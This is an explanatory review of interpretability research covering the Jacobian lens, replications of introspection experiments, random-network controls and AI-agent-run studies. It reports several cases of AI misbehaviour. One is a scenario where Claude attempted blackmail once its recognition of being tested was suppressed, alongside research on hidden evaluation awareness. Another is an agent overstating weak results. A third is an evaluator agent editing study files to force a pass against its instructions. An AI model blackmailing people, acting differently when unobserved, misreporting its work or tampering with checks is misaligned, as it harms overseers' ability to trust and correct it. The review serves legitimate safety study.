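The right-hand side is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the output from the activation. The two sides can differ when the condition fails. For f(h) = h³ in one dimension, the derivative is 3h². If h has a standard normal distribution, the average derivative and the best slope are both 3. But if h is either 1 or −1, the average derivative is 3 while the best slope is 1, because the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on a line of slope 1. Yan and colleagues find that this kind of error and the error from treating a curved function as a straight line are both largest in the early layers, which would help to explain the noise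 there.

The theory seems to conflict with one of Nanda's arguments. Nanda thinks the J-lens beats the tuned lens because linear prediction picks up everything correlated with a concept, whereas a derivative isolates the concept's own effect. If the prediction and the derivative were equal, the J-lens would not have this advantage. They probably differ because a model's output depends on the rest of the text as well as on one activation. The Jacobian holds the rest of the text fixed, but a prediction from the activation alone also reflects whatever tends to accompany that activation.

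Other tests of the methodological claim found smaller or less clear advantages. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested how consistently lens directions affect the output across layers, positions and contexts. Their effects were more consistent than those of random directions in every open model. In Qwen3-14B, though, directions from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, had effects about as large after the first five. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) searched Minerva-7B for words that the model represented internally but suppressed. In the workspace layers, the J-lens detected such words on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21, but the paper warns that the counts alone do not show which lens is right.

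Differences this small are hard to interpret when every team writes its own questions. WorkspaceBench, which mischief describes as a benchmark for global workspace lenses, gives researchers a common set of tasks, which should make it harder to favour a new lens through the choice of prompts. It is less useful for testing the scientific claim that models have a workspace, because ranking workspace lenses assumes that one exists.

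### Whether the lens helps auditors

The practical claim has been tested less than the others. Nanda thinks the lens is good for generating hypotheses about why a model did something and less good for confirming them. In one of its applications of the lens, Anthropic studied a scenario in which Claude could blackmail an engineer. According to Goltsev, Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 normal runs. After the researchers removed representations such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, apparently because it no longer recognised the test.

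Nanda is cautious about this result because removing those representations also makes the model less likely to write words such as "this is a test", and their absence alone may change how it continues. One could check this by blocking the words in the output while leaving the activations untouched. If blackmail rose just as much, the effect would not depend on what the model had recognised internally.

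*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested a related use on a model built to study awareness of being evaluated that a model does not mention. The researchers tried to use the J-lens readout just before the model's answer to predict whether the model would produce a particular marker. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Anthropic's list of test-related words had a median AUC of 0.531 across four benchmarks. A longer list reached 0.717 but was near chance on one benchmark, at 0.516.

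The longer list used the same kind of readout, so the choice of words caused much of the weakness. This is a problem for an auditor, who must choose the words before knowing what is hidden in the model. Even with the better list, the lens would rank a random pair of cases in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time. That accuracy is good enough to suggest which transcripts to read first, but far too low to clear a model.

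## What a failed replication on another model shows

Several of Anthropic's findings on Claude have not replicated in open models. In Wang and Reid's study, for example, Qwen never reported an injected concept. Concluding from such a result that the original report was wrong requires assumptions about both models and about the test.

### The argument and its premises

Suppose researchers report an effect in model A, and someone else looks for it in model B without finding it. The full argument against the original report is:

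1. If the effect is real in A, it is also present in B.
2. If it is present in B, this test would have found it.
3. The test did not find it.
4. So the effect is not real in A.

The argument is valid, but people usually state only the last two lines. Without the first two, a null result on B has five possible explanations:

- The effect is specific to A, perhaps because of how its developer trained it.
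- B is too weak. A model that cannot answer two-step questions has no intermediate step to find.
- The implementation is faulty.
- The metric is unsuitable. The code works, but it measures something that the effect does not change.
- The original report was mistaken.

Some illustrative numbers show how much a null result should change our minds. Suppose we are 80% confident that the effect is real in A, and think that a real effect in A has a 60% chance of extending to B. The test detects the effect 70% of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm. If the effect is real in A, the chance of a null result on B is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58. If it isn't real in A, assume that it is absent from B too, so a null result is certain. Our confidence in the original report after a null result is then

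0.8 × 0.58 / (0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.70

After the null result, confidence that A has the effect falls from 80% to 70%, and confidence that B has it falls from 48% to 22%. With a better test, one that detects a real effect 95% of the time, they would fall to 63% and 4%. The null result is therefore mainly evidence about B, even with the better test. It would be stronger evidence about A if we had more reason to expect a real effect in A to extend to B. If we were 95% sure that it would, a null result from the better test would reduce our confidence in the effect in A to 28%.

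The second premise can fail even when the code is correct. Wang and Reid fitted lenses to Ouro and Huginn, which reuse their layers. They first used the state after the final pass as the target, as one would for a standard transformer, and the readouts failed on both models. They then changed only the target, and interventions along the new lens directions altered the models' answers as predicted. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they might have reported that these models have nothing like a workspace.

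### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

The GPT-2 study compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). Its main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next-token prediction on 60 prompts not used in fitting. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The J-lens did better at the remaining layer, by one rank. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked the model's top prediction in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43 throughout.

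A faulty implementation is the first thing to suspect, and the study's author checked for one in two ways. Replacing the J-lens matrix with the identity gave exactly the logit lens, as it should. The code's results also matched direct measurement once it used 64-bit numbers. These checks make an error in the calculus unlikely, but they might not catch a wrong convention, such as taking an activation from the neighbouring layer. A useful third check would have been to run the same code on a model for which someone else had already published J-lens readouts.

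The author fitted the first lens on only 30 sequences, but refitting on 150 made almost no difference. Ten sequences were enough for good results on Claude, so the small sample probably did not cause the failure.

The J-lens's results depended heavily on how many positions the fit skipped at the start of each text. With none skipped, its average rank in the early layers was 8,320. Skipping 16, which Wang and Reid describe as the original recipe, improved it to 1,937, and skipping 32 improved it to 408. The J-lens still lost at every layer, but this twentyfold improvement, with no sign of levelling off, suggests that the start of each text was distorting the fit. I would not treat any of these ranks as the best the J-lens can do on GPT-2.

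The bigger problem with the GPT-2 study is its metric, next-token prediction. The J-lens was also the worst lens at predicting Claude's next token, which Gurnee and colleagues call "a feature rather than a defect". So on this measure, the study reproduced one of Anthropic's results.

The case for the J-lens rests on tests of whether it finds unspoken steps and whether its directions affect the model's answers. On Claude's two-step questions, removing a J-lens direction changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swaps along J-lens directions also changed the answer more often. The GPT-2 study included neither kind of test.

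The study's second test is more relevant. The J-lens also takes later outputs into account, so it might be good at predicting words further ahead. To test this, the author compared the probabilities that the two lenses gave to the tokens one to five positions later. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability.) On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at the shortest distance to 7.3 at the longest. It was smaller than on GPT-2 small at every distance, although the author took its growth as a sign that scale makes things worse.

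Even this test penalises a lens for showing intermediate steps. Suppose a text continues with "eight", and the J-lens gives "spider" a probability of 0.9 and "eight" 0.001, while the logit lens gives "eight" 0.5. The J-lens scores worse by ln(0.5) − ln(0.001) ≈ 6.2 nats, although it has correctly shown the step that led to the answer. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* likewise concludes that the method is good at finding "slow, output-coupled features", which need not include the next word.

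Using GPT-2 also favoured the logit lens, which works unusually well on that model. The study's author acknowledges this, and cites an earlier comparison of four models with about 125 million parameters in which an improved lens clearly beat the logit lens only on OPT-125m. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. On OPT, the same J-lens might have won easily. The result depends on how well each lens suits the model, so losing to the logit lens on GPT-2 doesn't show that the J-lens reads nothing there.

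GPT-2 may also be too weak for tests that involve an intermediate step. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is about twelve times the size of GPT-2 small, could not answer the spider question. A fairer test would need prompts that have a known intermediate step and that GPT-2 answers correctly, and there may not be many of these. Until someone runs such a test, the study supports the narrower conclusion that the J-lens is a poor way to track how GPT-2 arrives at its next-word prediction.

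### Introspection on Llama 3.1 405B

The second case is harder because the metric closely followed the original. Anthropic's injected-thought test comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and injected the resulting vector while asking the model whether it detected a thought. An answer counted as introspection only if it met four criteria:

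- It said that there was an injected thought.
- It named the right concept.
- It reported the detection before mentioning the concept, so that the model could not have inferred the injection from its own words.
- It was coherent.

Claude Opus 4.1 met all four in about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Most other Claude models did worse. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one.

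An independent researcher tried to reproduce this on Llama 3.1 405B, the closest open-weight match to an Opus-class model that they could find. The main experiment injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, using five strengths and two versions of the prompt. Another Claude model graded the answers against the four criteria. None of the 400 injection trials succeeded, and there were no false alarms in 80 control trials. Weak injections left the text coherent but without the concept, while strong ones produced the concept in gibberish, such as long runs of the word "caps". Testing more finely spaced strengths between these extremes produced no successes, and neither did injecting at layers 70, 90 and 100.

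The researcher tentatively concluded that introspection depends on Anthropic's particular post-training, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The researcher also listed several reasons for doubt, including 8-bit weights, different injection software and only two concepts.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends reporting a bound on how large an effect the experiment could have missed, instead of just reporting that a difference was not significant. If only one of the five strengths was suitable, the main experiment had 80 useful trials. Zero successes in 80 would rule out a success rate above about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. That is well below Opus's 20%, so the result is strong evidence that Llama does not match Opus for these two concepts at this layer.

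A failed replication that tests only two concepts is weak evidence about other concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B and found 258 that the model detected less than 32% of the time. Two concepts drawn at random from the 500 would both be in that group about 27% of the time. Running more trials with the same two concepts would not show whether the model detects others.

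The layer was probably a bad choice too. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran a version of the experiment on the same Llama model with 821 concepts. Detection was highest at layer 30 and lowest around layers 70 and 80, close to the layer the other researcher used. The model's output became almost completely incoherent at strength 11, about where it broke down for the other researcher. If the two strength scales are comparable, three of the five strengths in the main null experiment were too high to work.

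These positive results come from a looser test. Lederman and Mahowald's rates leave out incoherent answers, and their grader accepted loosely related concepts as correct. They also asked the model whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, which it had no way of knowing. At many layers, it said yes about as often as when asked about itself, so some of the apparent detections probably reflect only a tendency to say yes. Llama can sometimes report that something is there and name it, but nobody has shown that it meets Lindsey's four criteria, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other.

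### A softer measure on Qwen

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the concept and asked the model about it. They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes", which is more sensitive than sampling answers. With a plain prompt, the injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

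| Study | Model | Concepts | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | All four criteria | About 20% at the best layer and strength |
| The null study | Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | All four criteria | 0 of 400 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 821 | Claiming detection; naming the concept | 4.3–31.7%; 0.7–12.9%, depending on the layer |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 821 | Claiming detection; naming the concept | 3.6–53.9%; 1.3–13.9%, depending on the layer |
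| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 9 | Probability of "yes" | 0.3% with a plain prompt, 39.9% with the document |

The null result on Llama and the positive one on Qwen2.5 differ in both model and measure. With the plain prompt, 400 sampled answers from Qwen would contain about one "yes", so a strict test would probably have given a null result there too. Conversely, when Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which Llama denied an injection, "yes" was far more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers than in trials without an injection. In both models, this signal weakened before it reached the output.

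The softer measure has its own weakness, because an injection might push the model towards "yes" on every question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that this explained all of the apparent yes-or-no detection in its own experiments. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked control questions with obvious answers, and the probabilities moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. This small shift does not rule out a general push towards "yes", because a probability very close to zero barely moves even after a large push.

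The ambiguous questions are a much better control. A push large enough to raise the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds by about 82, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 99%. On questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the probability moved by at most 8 points, so a uniform push cannot explain the result. However, it moved by up to 26 points on questions that often confuse the model, so part of the effect may come from the model's uncertainty.

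The choice of prompt alone can produce a null result. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) failed to reproduce detection on Qwen2.5-72B. With their own plain prompt, they got only 55% accuracy on that model, where guessing gives 50%. Adding any of their documents, even one about gardening, raised accuracy to between 79% and 94%. On Llama 3.3 70B, however, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. Testing two models with the same prompt is therefore not always a fair comparison.

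Detection is unlikely to depend on something specific to Anthropic, since models from several other developers also show it. Post-training does seem to matter. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B published snapshots from each stage of its training, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found reliable detection only after the stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Anthropic's version of this training might still explain why Opus passes the stricter test, but comparing one Claude model with one Llama model cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of size, architecture or data.

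### Which parts of a finding should carry over

Whether a null result on B counts against a claim also depends on what the claim says that A and B have in common. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another:

- Functional: it does the same job.
- Developmental: it appears at a similar point in training.
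- Positional: it sits at a similar depth, either in the same layer or at the same fraction of the way through.
- Relational: it interacts with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: it occupies a similar region of the model's weights or activations.

Trott tracked when and where certain attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, came to attend mainly to the previous token. The study covered four sizes of the Pythia model, each trained from several random starting points. These heads appeared at nearly the same time in every model, after about two billion tokens of training, but their positions varied considerably. Someone who looked for such a head only in the layer where another model had it could easily have missed it and wrongly reported that it was absent.

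That may be what happened with Llama. The null study started from layer 84 because injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through Opus, which assumes the mechanism sits at the same relative depth in both models. Lederman and Mahowald's best layer in Llama was about a quarter of the way through, so the positional claim seems to fail for Llama. There is some support for a weaker functional claim, that the model can sometimes detect when someone has altered its activations. The relational claim is still open. In Gemma, early features that respond to an injection suppress later ones that would otherwise make the model answer "no", but the null study did not look for such a circuit in Llama.

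Even the functional question about the J-lens is unanswered for GPT-2, because next-token ranks cannot show whether directions in the activations carry unspoken steps that the model then uses. A proper test might find such directions at different depths from those in Claude. That result would count against Anthropic's account of the layer bands, but not against its claim that the lens can find intermediate steps.

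Trott regards function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and the other four as further ways to compare them. This seems right to me, although researchers could then easily rescue a claim by dropping whichever correspondence failed. They can avoid this by stating beforehand which correspondences they expect and in which models. Trott points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like. A claim about "language models" therefore needs at least a list of the models it is meant to cover, and a model that gives a null result should be removed from the list.

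### Repeating the original result first

A better design starts with the original model. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a 2024 paper by Ortu and colleagues about what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model knows. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can complete with "Apple" or "Google". The original paper found that a few specialised attention heads largely determine the outcome in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B.

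The team first repeated the experiments on those two models with a corrected version of the original code. Ortu and colleagues had said that each model could answer all 10,000 of its prompts correctly, but the team found that GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179. The main findings held up after the team filtered the prompts properly. In GPT-2 small, strengthening two heads' attention to the false word raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

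They then ran the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The logit lens showed almost nothing in the first 15 layers, and only one head strongly favoured the false answer. Switching that head off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

The earlier steps make most of the five explanations for this weaker result unlikely. The original finding held up on the original models, so it was not simply a mistake. The team used only prompts for which Llama could produce the correct fact, so the model was not too weak. A coding error is unlikely because the code had just produced the expected effect on two other models, though an error that affects only Llama remains possible. The two main explanations left are that Llama spreads the work over more heads, or that the logit lens fails to identify the right ones. Dotsinski and colleagues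 say they cannot tell which is correct. One way to find out would be to strengthen or switch off every head in turn and record the answers, without using the logit lens to choose candidates.

The team also kept the original models, so they could change the prompts separately. On GPT-2 small, rewriting the second sentence as a question raised the share of true answers from 5% to 50% without any change to the heads. If they had changed the wording and the model together, they could have mistaken the prompt's effect for a difference between models.

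Outsiders cannot start with Claude, but they can start with an open model that already shows the effect. For the J-lens, they could use Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which two separate implementations have found the same unspoken step. For introspection, they could use Gemma3-27B, which is far cheaper to run than a model with 405 billion parameters. This lets them test their code before renting eight H100s. If it doesn't reproduce the effect, the problem is probably in the code or the settings.

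## When a finding repeats but its explanation is wrong

Even if the code reproduces the effect on the original model, the researchers' explanation of it can be wrong. A result is reproducible if the same number comes out again, and valid if the number means what the researchers claim. The easiest checks, hashing files and re-running code, mostly test reproducibility.

In 2009, neuroscience researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by luck. At the usual 5% threshold, 600 tests on pure noise give 30 "significant" results on average. Anyone who re-ran the same analysis on the same scans would have found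 the same spots.

### Random networks that look interpretable

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis produces an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The usual test system is a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations from such networks with several popular methods, including probes (simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's activations), sparse autoencoders and methods that search for circuits.

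A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature stands for one concept. There may be tens of thousands of features, so a language model usually describes each one based on the texts that activate it. The description gets a high score if a language model can use it to tell where the feature is active.

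In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model, but the random versions scored somewhat lower on the smallest.

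The scoring method does not give high scores to everything. When the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that the same word never produced the same input twice, the scores fell to about chance. A random network processes the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to one particular word, and a language model can describe that feature accurately. That accuracy is not evidence that the network learned anything. The variety of tokens that features responded to did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random ones they mostly still responded to only one or a few.

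*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze part of the autoencoder at random values instead of randomising the model. These autoencoders came within 3–8% of fully trained ones on a test that uses five features at a time to detect a concept. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that the trained features are the model's own concepts.

### Testing an explanation against alternatives

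As a remedy, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error. They would then report the remaining error and the uncertainty, and test the explanation against specific alternatives.

One alternative is that a random network would have given an equally good result. To test it, researchers run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the model and count how many score at least as well as the real one. If k of them do, the p-value is

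p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

For example, if 7 of 100 random copies match the trained model, p = 8/101 ≈ 0.08, which is not significant at the 5% level. If none do, p = 1/101 ≈ 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes this test for several probes, each with 100 random copies. In the first experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes on every layer did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network's activations still carry a lot of information about which words a review contains, so a probe can learn that "terrible" suggests a negative one. This shows that probes should be compared with probes on random networks rather than with chance. The result isn't good evidence that BERT computes nothing about sentiment, though, because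 the trained model's advantage grew in later layers.

Another experiment tested a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. It used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. Probes on the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly. By the end of the network, the trained layers were far ahead of the random ones, with a z-score of about 25. The trained layers seem to add some geographic information, but most of what the probes find is already in the embeddings.

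The spider readout could have the same weakness. "Spider" does not occur in "the animal that spins webs", but its embedding is probably close to that of "webs". One could test this by keeping a model's embeddings, randomising its layers, fitting a new J-lens and checking the rank of "spider". If "spider" still ranked near the top, the original readout would be poor evidence that the trained layers identify the animal.

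Some explanations pass a comparison with random networks but still have plausible alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A model receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the model outputs 1 if either component is 1. One team switches off B, sees that the output is still always right, and reports that A produces it. Another team switches off A and reports that B produces it. Both experiments replicate perfectly, but each explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the other component, which can also produce the right output alone.

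Repeating either experiment will never settle the disagreement. Settling it requires an experiment for which the two explanations predict different outputs. If X is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the explanation that only B matters predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that only A matters in the same way.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A later study found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared because their methods differed. The France–China swap has a similar problem, because repeating it successfully would make the effect more certain without making the two-step explanation much more likely.

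### How common words inflate lens scores

A lens can also perform well without reading much from the activation. GPT-2's last step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the activation is. In the GPT-2 study, in which the J-lens lost to the logit lens at next-token prediction, the correlation between this output bias and the logarithm of each token's frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens was about 0.66. Both lenses use the same last step, so both tend to give common tokens higher scores regardless of the activation.

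A lens can get a good rank-based score without using the activation at all. For example, a lens could always list the vocabulary from the most common token to the rarest. If the model's top prediction is among the 200 most common tokens on 40 of 60 prompts, this lens gets a median rank of 200 or better, out of 50,257. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, that would easily beat the real J-lens.

An actual case came from an attempt to improve the J-lens. When only the largest 1% of the numbers in its matrices were kept, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, up from none. Anyone with the same files could have reproduced those 7 wins exactly, but they were not good evidence that the lens had improved. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining numbers traced back to two positions in GPT-2's residual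 stream that researchers already knew to have abnormally large values.

Looking at the words this lens returned was enough to reveal the problem. A more general check is to score each prompt's readout against the answer to a different prompt. The score would barely change if the lens always returns the same nine tokens, but it should fall sharply if the readout depends on the activation.

Frequency did not explain the study's main result. After the author subtracted the bias, the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. At the earliest layer, the subtraction raised the median rank from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens.

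### Circuit scores that depend on the ablation

A circuit is a set of components in a model that together carry out some task. The most studied one, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure what percentage of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one remains. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness. "Interpretability in the Wild", the paper that identified the GPT-2 small circuit, reported 87%.

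Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable settings. An ablation can replace a component's output with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on a different prompt. It can also target whole components or only the connections between them. Some combinations gave scores well above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which means the ablated model preferred the wrong name.

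Even the order of averaging and dividing mattered. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit alone does so by 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the full model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Both procedures are reproducible, and a paper could describe either as "average faithfulness".

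Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the right answer was known. In one, a particular connection carries only token positions. Ablating the connection by replacing its contents with zeros breaks the program, so by that test it belongs in the circuit. But it does not belong if the test is to replace its contents with those from another prompt, which changes nothing because the positions are the same in every prompt. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a task depends on the ablation method.

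Later studies found that the circuits can be just as unstable as the scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that, on a number-comparison task in a Llama model, two changes to the settings of an automatic search method reduced a circuit's overlap with the typical circuit to 0.086. Overlap is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them, so circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.086 share only about 16% of their connections.

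Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the most extreme scores on individual prompts are mostly harmless, because they come from how researchers define faithfulness. The score is divided by the full model's preference, so it becomes enormous when that preference is very weak, as with the 500% above. They also developed a search method that generally found more stable circuits when they drew new prompts of the same kind.

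Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and found that the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. They doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers every wording of a task. So a replication that reuses the original templates may confirm a circuit only for those templates, even if the paper's title describes one for the whole task.

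### Features that depend on the random seed

A seed sets the random numbers from which a sparse autoencoder's training starts, so a re-run with the same seed should give much the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other autoencoder pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For a smaller one on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of features still had no counterpart after the researchers had trained nine autoencoders.

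Unshared features were harder to describe on average, but some looked excellent. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest counterpart in an autoencoder trained with another seed responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder could easily have presented the Supreme Court feature as one of the model's own concepts. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

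A larger follow-up study makes the problem look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing under another seed, though most features reappeared almost always or almost never. Removing the unstable features barely affected the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they fire.

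Different seeds tended to pick different directions within the same region of the activation space, so the unstable features were not just noise. For example, suppose one autoencoder has the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No feature in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the other, so none count as shared, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. A claim about that space would replicate even though a claim about any single feature would not.

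The J-lens largely avoids this problem because it has no random starting point. The same model, corpus and conventions give the same result, though that result can still misrepresent what the model is doing.

### Research by AI agents: MechEvalAgent

AI agents can now produce interpretability studies much faster than people can check them. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system based on Claude Code that runs a study's code as well as reading its report. They tested it on 30 studies. AI agents wrote 20 of these, ten replicating known findings and ten answering open questions, and human researchers wrote the other ten.

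MechEvalAgent uses a checklist to assess a study's coherence, reproducibility and generalizability. The coherence checks compare the plan, code, results and conclusions with one another. The reproducibility checks run the code, and then an agent tries to repeat the study from the plan and code without seeing the report, so that it cannot copy the conclusions. The generalizability checks test whether the finding holds for a new model or new data.

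Over 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. These figures overstate the problems. Some failures were only missing packages or errors that the original agent fixed a few steps later. MechEvalAgent also checked each item three times and counted it as failed if any check failed. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a sound study with eight items would fail at least one item 38% of the time.

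One agent studied how GPT-2 predicts acronyms and reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit. The replication got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention, while the replicating agent followed the written instructions and used all of them. Rerunning the original code would have given 0.66 every time, so it would not have exposed the omission. Although the replication's score was higher, the mismatch was still a problem, because the report described an experiment that the original agent had not run.

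In another case, an agent's conclusion did not match its own measurement, which was not in dispute. The agent had looked for the circuit behind the John and Mary sentences and concluded that what it found "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so on average it slightly favored the wrong one. Miller and colleagues' findings suggest that a different ablation might have given a better score, but this score is not strong support. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent drew on the published finding from its training data. This is a particular danger when agents replicate famous results, because the expected answer is already in their training data.

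MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, and 51 that they missed. The 20 it missed included a figure that a report presented as a general result but that came from a single translation task. The three experts were among the paper's authors, and each study had only one reviewer. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The agent that repeats a study runs the same model as the agent that wrote it, in a fresh session, so both may misread an instruction in the same way.

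### Controls to add, and when they are too strict

A replication that follows the original protocol exactly will also repeat its blind spots. These additions would catch most of the problems above:

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Run the whole analysis on copies of the model with randomised layers | The result comes from the embeddings or the architecture |
| Score each readout against the answer to another prompt, and count the distinct top words | The lens mostly names common words |
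| Repeat each intervention with random directions of the same size | Any disruption of that size would have the same effect |
| Use at least two kinds of ablation, and show the scores for individual prompts | The score reflects one choice of method |
| Change the seed, the sample of prompts and their wording | The finding belongs to one training run or one template |
| State a rival explanation in advance, and run an experiment on which the two disagree | The rival explains the result equally well |

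Random directions have already proved their worth for the J-lens: on Gemma-2-9b, removing them hurt reasoning almost as much as removing J-space directions did.

The main objection is that such controls can reject true findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the comparison measures only what the trained layers add. Heap and colleagues similarly argue that a random network still does some simple computation, which an autoencoder might describe faithfully.

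Correcting for word frequency can also go too far. The J-lens's corrected median rank is 40,992, much worse than the roughly 25,000 that shuffling GPT-2's vocabulary would give. This is probably because the model's top predictions are often common words, and the correction penalises a lens for ranking them highly.

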